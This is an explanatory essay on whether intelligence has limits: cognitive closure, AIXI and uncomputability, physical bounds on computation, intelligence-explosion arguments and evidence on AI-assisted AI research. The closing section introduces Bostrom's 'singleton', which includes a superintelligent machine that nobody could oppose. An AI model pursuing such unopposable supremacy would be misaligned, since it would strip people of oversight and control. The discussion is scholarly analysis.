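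Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, since they can't ask about them, whereas we can ask about consciousness. Being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we can answer it, but it weakens the comparison with monkeys. Our long failure to explain consciousness also isn't strong evidence that our minds can't explain it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we could never find out what stars are made of. Within about 25 years, chemists were identifying elements in the Sun from its light, using a method he hadn't thought of.

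### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

A mind running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. Speed alone may not be enough, though. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. Bostrom supports the idea that minds can differ in quality as well as speed with examples of people who are otherwise normal but lack a particular ability, such as recognising a tune. Slowness doesn't explain their difficulty, and there might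 likewise be talents that no human has. Deutsch could answer that someone who can't follow a tune can still understand the theory of harmony, but a mind may excel at things other than explaining.

Bostrom partly agrees with Deutsch. He thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they could ultimately achieve. The same might be true of humans if we managed to build a quality superintelligence, though we would then have exceeded our own abilities only by building another mind.

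### When more becomes different

Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, gives another reason to doubt that differences in speed and memory are only differences of degree. Suppose one mind performs a step every second and another is 10¹⁸ times as fast. If the number of steps in a task is the square of its size, a task of size one million takes 10¹² steps. The fast mind finishes in a millionth of a second, while the slow one needs about 32,000 years and could not finish within an 80-year life.

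The advantage is much smaller if a task requires trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, because each extra choice doubles the work. In 50 years without a break, the slow mind could handle 30 choices and the fast one only 90. Many problems of this type have shortcuts, especially if a good answer will do instead of the best one. So a huge advantage in resources can amount to a difference in kind on some problems and make little difference on others.

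Deutsch would let a computer do the 10¹² steps for us, but that doesn't always bring understanding. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. They also proved that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes. We know the result is true and how the program checked it, but nobody can say why the limit is 7,824.

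Deutsch can accept that there is a short explanation, which we could learn, or none at all, in which case no other mind has one either. An explanation that takes ten million pages and can't be shortened is harder for him to deal with. A person reading 300 pages a day would need 91 years to finish it, and would have forgotten the beginning long before the end. A mind with enough working memory might understand it at once.

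Deutsch can still call this a shortage of memory and speed, which people might fix by enlarging their brains as far as physics allows. He and his critics would then agree that people as they are now will never understand the explanation, but disagree about whether the enlarged mind that does understand it is still one of us.

### Trying to teach people what machines know

Neither universality nor closure is easy to test, because learning one difficult idea doesn't show that we can learn them all, and failing to learn one may just mean that we need a better teacher. The most useful test cases are those where a machine demonstrably has knowledge that people lack, so there is definitely something to learn.

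Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on further positions of the same kind. This supports Deutsch and Hassabis a little, since it shows that humans can learn at least some superhuman chess knowledge. But the researchers had first discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another program, so they didn't test the grandmasters on the concepts most likely to be too hard for them.

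A harder experiment would include those concepts and record how learning time grows as they become more complex. If the time rises steadily, people lack only speed and memory for this kind of knowledge. If learning stops abruptly at some level, and more time, simpler steps and written notes don't help, McGinn's view becomes more plausible, especially if people of very different ability stop at the same level. The scrambled photographs would also make a good test. People could almost certainly write a program to unscramble them, so the experimenters would have to decide in advance whether using it counts as learning to see the cat.

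## Does the idea of a most intelligent possible mind make sense?

Several critics reject the single scale of intelligence that people usually picture when they ask whether another mind could surpass ours. In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Alison Gopnik gives a reason to expect many dimensions. Young children are good at exploring, adults are good at exploiting what they already know, and being better at one tends to make a mind worse at the other. Tim Crane told Arnold that there is no such thing as superintelligence, because no single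 scale has a bacterium at the bottom and the philosopher David Chalmers at the top.

An essay in Notes from the Circus adds an objection about measurement, taken from the psychologist Joel Michell. Lengths can be added, so one plank can be twice as long as another, but nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. It may be more like the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. This is a good objection to drawing a straight line through test scores and calling it growth in intelligence. It doesn't affect the idea of a most intelligent mind, because a ranking can have a top without a unit of measurement, as the Mohs scale does with diamond.

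### Greatest and maximal minds

In mathematics, the greatest element of an order is above all the others, while a maximal element only needs to have nothing above it. Suppose minds have two abilities, memory and speed, and physics allows any pair of scores whose squares add up to no more than 100. A mind that scores 6 for memory and 8 for speed surpasses one that scores 5 and 5, and so does a mind that scores 8 and 6. Neither of these two surpasses the other, and no possible mind surpasses either, so both are maximal. So is every other mind whose squared scores add up to exactly 100, including one that scores 10 for memory and 0 for speed. None of them is the greatest, because the greatest would have to score 10 on both, which the limit rules out.

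If abilities trade off like this, "the most intelligent possible mind" doesn't refer to anything, as Kelly says. But "smarter than humans" still has a meaning. A mind that is at least as good as we are at everything, and better at some things, is smarter than we are however we weigh the abilities. Having many dimensions makes such cases rarer. If we draw two minds' scores at random on ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one of them wins on all ten is only 1 in 512. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either. It requires a mind to greatly exceed the best humans in practically every field, and we can check the fields one at a time. So Crane's conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

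Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. For that to be true, no possible mind could match a person at everything and be better at something. Someone exactly like you but with a better memory for names would be a counterexample, unless the better memory made something else worse, as it sometimes does. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man, Solomon Shereshevsky, who could recall long lists years later but had trouble with faces and abstract ideas. But such trade-offs depend on resources being fixed. A modern phone is a better calculator than a 1970s pocket calculator and a better camera than a 1970s instant camera, even though today's specialised cameras are better still. Kelly is probably right that a general-purpose mind will lose to specialists built with the same resources, but it could still outperform humans.

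Some trade-offs remain even with unlimited resources. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes two worlds in which only the first move matters. In one, pressing 1 sends the agent to heaven, where it gets full reward forever, and pressing 0 sends it to hell, where it gets none. In the other, the buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't do well in both, however clever it is, so no agent is greatest across all possible worlds. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is maximal across all possible worlds, so maximality can't single out a best mind either. Doing that requires deciding which worlds count and how much.

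### A mind that knows everything

An agent that knew which world it was in would press the right button in both. In one old tradition, the perfect mind knows everything. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that God knows all things, including the future, without reasoning from one to the next. He compared this to a person on a height who sees every traveller on a road at once, while someone walking on the road can't see who is behind him. Aquinas also ranked the angels by intellect, with the higher ones understanding through fewer and more general ideas. An all-knowing mind scores zero on Chollet's formula, but Aquinas considered the need to learn a sign of imperfection.

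Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea a scientific form in 1814. He imagined an intellect, later called Laplace's demon, that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and can analyse all these data. Unlike Aquinas's God, it has to work things out, but it could calculate the whole past and future, from the planets to the lightest atom.

In 1984 the philosopher Patrick Grim argued that there is no "everything" for a mind to know. Suppose there were a set of all truths. For every collection of truths in the set, there is a further truth about that collection, such as whether it includes the truth that grass is green. So there must be at least as many truths as collections. But Georg Cantor proved that the members of any set, even an infinite one, can form more collections than there are members. Three truths, for example, form eight collections, counting the empty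 one. The set of all truths would therefore have more members than it has, so it cannot exist.

Alvin Plantinga replied that an omniscient being only has to know each truth, and that the truths needn't form a set. Grim answered that the contradiction returns whenever we talk about all truths at once, with or without sets. Neither persuaded the other. Even if Grim is right, his argument doesn't identify any truth that a mind would have to miss, so it is more an objection to the phrase "knows everything" than to the possibility of any particular mind.

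David Wolpert, who helped prove the no-free-lunch theorems, also found something specific that a mind would get wrong. In 2008 he studied predictors that are part of the world they predict. If such a predictor is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", both yes and no are wrong. More speed or memory won't help, even in a deterministic world. Two predictors also can't both reliably predict each other. Suppose machine A predicts B's answer, while B predicts whether A will answer no. A is right only if their answers match, but B is right only if they differ.

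The difficulty in these questions also arises in ordinary forecasting, because people act on forecasts. Economists once argued that this made correct public predictions impossible. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered them in 1954. Suppose a radio station forecasts what share of drivers will take a bridge. If it forecasts 0%, 80% take the bridge because they expect it to be empty, and if it forecasts 100%, only 30% do. If the response falls steadily in between, a forecast of about 53% comes true. A correct forecast exists because the response has no jumps. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, as with a run on a bank, the forecaster still has to choose among them. The 2026 paper therefore proposes answering with a set of estimates instead of a single one.

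None of these limits applies to an observer outside the world who tells nobody what it foresees. A machine that people consult isn't such an observer, though Aquinas's God might be.

### How AIXI works

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, starts out knowing nothing in particular about its world. He built it by adding decisions to a theory of ideal prediction by Ray Solomonoff. On each turn, the agent does the following:

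1. It considers every program that could be running the world, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations and rewards as output.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), as in the formula for universal intelligence.
3. It discards the programs that don't fit what has happened so far.
4. For every possible plan, including what to do after each possible observation, it multiplies the reward the plan would earn under each remaining program by that program's weight, and adds up the results. It then takes the first action of the best plan.

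Suppose there are only three programs and two buttons. Program A is 3 bits long and always gives a reward of 1 for the left button and nothing for the right. Program B is 5 bits long and does the reverse. Program C is also 5 bits long, and it rewards the left button on the first turn and only the right button after that. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32. The agent presses left, because A and C together outweigh B. If it gets 1, it discards B. A still has four times the weight of C, so the agent presses left again. If it then gets nothing, only C remains, and it presses right from then on.

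The best plan already includes pressing an unpromising button if doing so would reveal which program is running and enough turns remain to benefit from knowing. Hutter therefore didn't have to add a rule for exploring.

Hutter ranks one agent at least as high as another if, whatever has happened so far, it can expect at least as much future reward by these weights. AIXI ranks highest by definition, because Hutter defined it as the agent that maximises this expected reward. The ranking also depends on the reference machine. But it shows that a greatest mind can exist once someone has fixed the worlds, their weights and how far ahead to look.

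How far ahead an agent looks matters a lot. Hutter imagines a worker who earns 4 days off by working 2 days in a row, and 100 days off by working 10. If he has 110 days to live, his best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. If he lives forever, he has no best plan, because he can always improve a plan by working one more day first. If he follows that reasoning, he never takes a holiday, which is the worst possible outcome.

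### Why nobody can run it

AIXI is impossible to compute because some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will. The infinite number of programs isn't the obstacle, since very long programs have so little weight that we could ignore them. But a short program that has produced nothing for a billion steps might produce an observation on the next step, and short programs have enough weight that this could change the decision. Running all the programs for longer and longer gives a sequence of choices that eventually settles on AIXI's, but nobody can ever be sure that it has settled.

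Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each one t steps per turn. Each program is a complete agent that outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To exclude programs that just output the maximum estimate, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their future reward.

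AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps per turn, plus a search for proofs that also takes exponential time. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is about the size of a short text message. If a computer performed 10¹⁸ steps a second and ran each program for only one step, it would need about 10²⁶⁵ times the age of the universe to choose one action. If every atom in the observable universe were such a computer, the choice would still take about 10¹⁸⁵ times the age of the universe.

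AIXItl also isn't the best agent for the computing time it uses. Hutter proves that, judged by these provable claims, it does at least as well as any admitted program that gets t steps per turn, but AIXItl needs 2^l times as many steps. Another program given that many steps might do better. Hutter would have preferred an agent that needs only t steps and matches every other agent with t steps, but he thought it might not exist.

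### Every predictor has a nemesis

AIXI can't be computed, and no program can match its generality, because every program that predicts sequences fails on some sequence that another program can produce. Suppose a program reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. We can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts from the digits before it, so the program is wrong every time. Another program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and flipping its answers.

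If the predictor starts with 0 and then always repeats the last digit, the sequence that defeats it is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, which a child could continue. This is called a diagonal argument, after Cantor's proof about sets. Guessing randomly doesn't help, because the program can calculate which digit the predictor is less likely to choose and output that one. The predictor then does no better than someone tossing a coin.

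In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) shows that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. The program that generates this sequence runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would have a complexity below n, and so would be one it has to learn. Legg also shows that a predictor can learn all these sequences with a complexity only slightly above n. For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

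Such power requires complexity, but complexity doesn't guarantee it. A program can contain a million bits of useless instructions and predict nothing, and a tiny program that always predicts 0 will eventually learn any sequence that becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning.

Legg also proves that, beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor it was about. That would give the predictor a short description, but Legg has shown that it can't have one. He estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of logic and reference machine. He applies both results to agents too, since an agent has to predict which actions will be rewarded. If he is right, people who build very general minds will have to rely mainly on experiments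 to find out how general those minds are.

### Is there an endless ladder?

We can always improve a computable predictor by adding the sequence that defeats it. The new program predicts that sequence until a digit doesn't match, then switches to the old predictor. It learns everything the old one learned plus one more sequence. So if we rank computable predictors by what they can eventually learn, none is the greatest, or even maximal.

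There is always a better predictor, but it doesn't follow that intelligence can grow without limit. The improved predictor is better at one sequence out of infinitely many, and most people wouldn't call it noticeably smarter. If we weight sequences by simplicity, as Hutter weights worlds, the weights of all computable sequences add up to a finite total. As n increases, Legg's predictors get as close to that total as we like without reaching it, just as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on keep increasing without passing 1. Kelly treats it as one question whether intelligence "can be expanded without limit", but improvements can continue forever even if the total improvement is finite.

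The abilities of any two predictors can be combined in a third, which runs both and follows whichever has made fewer mistakes so far. Legg uses this method in one of his proofs. The third predictor eventually learns everything that either of the others can learn, so the trade-offs between predictors come from limits on time and memory. The method doesn't work for agents that act, because an action can have permanent effects that prevent the agent from going back and trying another.

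AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor are above the whole ladder only because they aren't computable, and there are further ladders above them. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that giving machines an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, doesn't solve the problem. Machines with the oracle can produce new sequences, but none of the machines can compute the best predictor for those sequences. A stronger oracle leads to the same problem one level up. AIXI is therefore the best agent for computable worlds, by Hutter's weights, but not for every world that mathematics can describe. If our world is computable, the higher levels may not matter to us.

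### Putting the agent back into the world

AIXI avoids the diagonal argument only because it is not part of the worlds it considers. Much of the recent work on ideal agents makes the agents part of the worlds they consider, using the reflective oracles that Wyeth and Hutter favour. A machine can query a reflective oracle to find out whether the probability that some machine outputs 1 is above a given percentage. The machine it queries about may use the same oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

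Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would make the machine always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1, so either answer would be false. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. As with the bridge forecast, probabilities allow a middle answer that a plain yes or no rules out.

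With such an oracle, the best predictor for a class of machines can itself belong to the class, so the regress of ever stronger oracles ends. Kusum proves that such a predictor can also learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence, such as when every second digit repeats the one before it and the other digits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern. The version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter made to predict its own actions failed for the same reason. They found that rescaling its probabilities to add up to one fixes this in worlds without chance, but they don't know whether it also works in worlds with chance.

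Once an agent is part of its world, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the best action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses two identical copies of an AI agent that play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. On one standard theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Defecting earns more whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1. An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else treats its choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

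Exact copies clearly do better by cooperating, but an agent that overestimates how similar the other player is may end up with 0. The paper argues that an agent that prefers simple explanations should expect similarity, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. That is a reason to expect similarity in general, but it is weak evidence about the particular stranger an agent is dealing with. If people can't agree on which of these two agents chooses better, they won't agree on which is more intelligent.

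*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes another kind of ideal agent, one that predicts how much reward each action will bring without first modelling the world. It has the same problem of self-reference, which a reflective oracle can again solve. The agent also sometimes acts at random, and a little randomness can make an ideal agent better. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that any agent without randomness, including AIXI, has some environment in which it never settles to within 0.25 of the best achievable result, on a scale from 0 to 1.

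All these ideal agents assume unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter consider that a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself. A real computer, though, has a fixed amount of memory, so it can run only finitely many programs. If we also fix the worlds, their weights and the goal, at least one of those programs must get the highest score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls such a program boundedly optimal and thinks AI research should aim for it. It would be the most intelligent mind possible on that machine, by that standard. But even with only 1,000 bits of memory, there are far too many programs to find it by trying them all.

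## How far would physics let intelligence grow?

The best program for a computer depends on how much memory and time the computer has, so any limit on computers also limits the minds that could run on them. The human brain uses about 20 watts. Nobody knows exactly how much computing it does, because nobody knows which of its processes matter for thinking. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated that reproducing the work of the neurons and their connections would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does roughly that many simple operations a second, but it needs 700 watts.

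### The cost of erasing a bit

When a computer resets a bit to 0, some trace of the old value has to remain, because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. If the trace isn't elsewhere in the memory, it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing a bit this way takes at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (about 300 kelvins), the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

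That is seven million times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, but his figure is a count of operations, and one operation may erase many bits. If each erased a thousand, the brain would be within a factor of 7,000 of the limit.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. The operation AND outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out the input from a 0. NOT loses nothing, because running it again restores the original. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without losing information. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory is blank again. In principle, therefore, there is no minimum amount of energy that thinking must use up. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing it, so any machine that runs for long must use some energy.

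### One kilogram of matter

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for anything to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time gets shorter as energy increases. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all of the kilogram's mass became usable energy, the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one slows down in proportion. The number of distinguishable states also limits the computer's memory, to about 2 × 10³¹ bits if its volume is one litre.

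No one expects to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He thinks a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit in each atomic nucleus could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is still 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity and lowers the top speed a thousandfold for calculations that can run in parallel and a billionfold for those that must run step by step.

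Two other limits predate Lloyd's. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann put the maximum processing rate at about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Critics said he had misread the uncertainty principle, but his figure is only about four times lower than Lloyd's. Under Jacob Bekenstein's bound, the most information a region can hold is proportional to its radius multiplied by its energy. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume, that is about 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate, but only black holes reach the bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5,000 terabytes, and it would evaporate almost at once.

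### Stars, and whether to wait for the cold

A civilisation that wanted more could surround a star with a shell of machinery and use all its light. At room temperature, the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Colder machinery could do more erasures with the same light, but cold surfaces radiate heat poorly. At 300 kelvins, the shell would need a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to shed its heat. At 30 kelvins, it could do ten times as many erasures but would have to be a hundred times as wide, and a signal would take about two days to cross it.

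Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest waiting for space to cool before computing. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvins and will settle near 10⁻³⁰ kelvins in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. They offer this as a reason why we see no aliens, who may be dormant until computing takes less energy. Because the temperature will eventually stop falling, waiting will at some point bring no further gain. Without that limit, the aliens would always gain by waiting longer and would never start computing.

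Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a computer needn't send its waste heat into space. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can move disorder out of the memory and into the cold body. The number of bits it can erase before the two temperatures are equal doesn't depend on how cold space is. Until a civilisation controlled all the matter within reach and had used up every such temperature difference, it would therefore gain nothing by waiting for space to cool. Stars meanwhile burn their fuel whether anyone uses it or not, which is a reason to hurry.

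The objection seems right for a universe that still has hot stars and cold dust, but it doesn't remove the overall limit. Sandberg and colleagues point out that with finite resources and a minimum temperature, any civilisation can do only a finite number of erasures, regardless of timing.

### What more computation buys

Extra speed helps least when the only method is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each added choice doubles the number of combinations, so a millionfold gain in speed, which is about 20 doublings, allows only about 20 more choices in the same time. The table assumes that checking a combination takes one operation and that, for the Sun, each operation requires one erasure.

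| Machine | Operations a second | Choices it can exhaust in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, on Carlsmith's estimate | 10¹⁵ | 74 |
| A million times the brain | 10²¹ | 94 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 157 |
| The Sun's whole output at room temperature | 10⁴⁷ | 181 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 193 |

Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. Even at one operation per combination, that is too few to try every combination of 400 yes-or-no choices.

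Many problems can be solved without trying every possible answer. A thousand names can be arranged in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ orders, but a phone can alphabetise them in an instant without trying each one. Finding methods like that is a large part of what we mean by intelligence, and one good method can help more than a computer powered by a whole star. Most computer scientists expect that some search problems have no such method, but nobody has proved it.

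Prediction has a similar limit in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate keep the forecast useful for about 20 more days, because a thousand is about 2¹⁰, or ten doublings. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and forecasts may never reach beyond a few weeks.

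*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds that even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could lose a game stacked against it. Extra intelligence can still be useful despite these limits. Someone who can't forecast next month's rain can still build a roof, and a mind that is bad at predicting a system may be very good at controlling it.

### The argument for an explosion

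All these limits are far above the brain, so they leave room for enormous growth, which might be fast if machines did the research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

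Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the argument into three premises. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Second, people will soon extend it to surpass the most intelligent person. Third, this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the best of us as the best of us are beyond a mouse. The second premise needs a method that people can improve. Conceiving children is the usual way to produce human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Chalmers thinks machine learning is more promising, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

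For the third premise, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. But he points out that the gains might halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. In that case every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none gets more than about 21% above the starting point. So Good was wrong to say "unquestionably", because his reasoning shows that each machine is better than the last but not by how much.

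Chalmers also shows that the argument needs only an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and another ability we care about that rises with it, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Scientific ability might well rise with programming ability, but it's less obvious that wisdom would. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough support for the growth they assume.

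Chollet argued for diminishing returns in a 2017 essay. He said that no human brain has ever designed anything smarter than itself, that civilisation does that kind of work, and that a brain contributes little without the culture and tools around it. He added that science already improves itself, since it produces the instruments and software that scientists use. Yet progress has been roughly steady even as the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because discoveries get harder and larger groups are harder to coordinate. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

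One difficulty for Chollet is that whether progress is "steady" depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year improves its rating linearly but its odds exponentially. Another difficulty is that scientists' tools have improved greatly while their brains have hardly changed. If AI systems did the research, the researchers would improve too, and a company could copy them. Chollet may still be right that they would run into external bottlenecks, such as slow experiments, but people can measure whether that happens.

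### Is AI research feeding on itself yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI's help with AI research is enough to keep progress speeding up even if companies hire no more people and buy no more chips.

If researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, the same training takes 1% less computing power. The paper estimates that this adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, the better model raises research productivity by about 1%. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so the paper assumes that 1% more research yields about 1% more efficiency, matching the original improvement. Progress accelerates if each point adds more than 15%, because each round then produces a larger gain than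 the last. If it adds less, the gains die away unless people keep adding resources.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the staff probably overestimated their gain.

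This result is easy to overturn because it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The same paper lists another estimate, that efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. With only that change, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is above it. But technical workers in a different survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only 4% per point, which is below the threshold on either estimate. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

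An average over two years also hides any recent change, and there are signs that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But more research ideas may not help much if there aren't enough chips to test them. AI might also improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, but less at everything else.

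*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. This result describes what could follow from full automation and isn't evidence that full automation is near.

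### Where growth would stop

In a model with explosive growth, capability can become infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. He shows that the time between generations of AI would have to shrink towards zero, and it is hard to imagine every part of the process speeding up that much. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but developing a better training method takes months, and building a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over from people, continue for a while at a fast but constant rate, and then level off.

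Even without an explosion, exponential growth can't last long in a fixed amount of matter. Going from 10¹⁵ operations a second to Lloyd's limit for a kilogram takes only 119 doublings, or 238 years at one doubling every two years. Spreading to other stars would help, but using all 200 billion stars in the galaxy would add fewer than 38 doublings over using one, and reaching them would take at least tens of thousands of years.

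Better programs could keep improving a mind after its hardware had stopped growing. For any fixed set of tasks, the improvements would end with the best program that machine could run, which Russell calls boundedly optimal, but finding it could take longer than the stars will last. Progress would therefore most likely slow over a long period, with smaller and less frequent improvements, and the minds might never be able to tell whether they had found the last one.

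Growth could also level off far below the limits set by physics. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Two AI systems that began with different designs might stop at different levels. Either could start growing again if someone found a better design, so even a pause of a thousand years wouldn't prove that intelligence had reached its final form.

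## Would the most capable intelligence be one mind or many?

A growing intelligence could add new hardware to a single mind or divide it among many. I. J. Good pictured one machine designing its successor, and much of the later writing about superintelligence also describes a single agent. Others think intelligence has always grown through cooperation, so its most capable form would be more like a society than a single mind.

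### Why there might be only one

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could oppose would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually.

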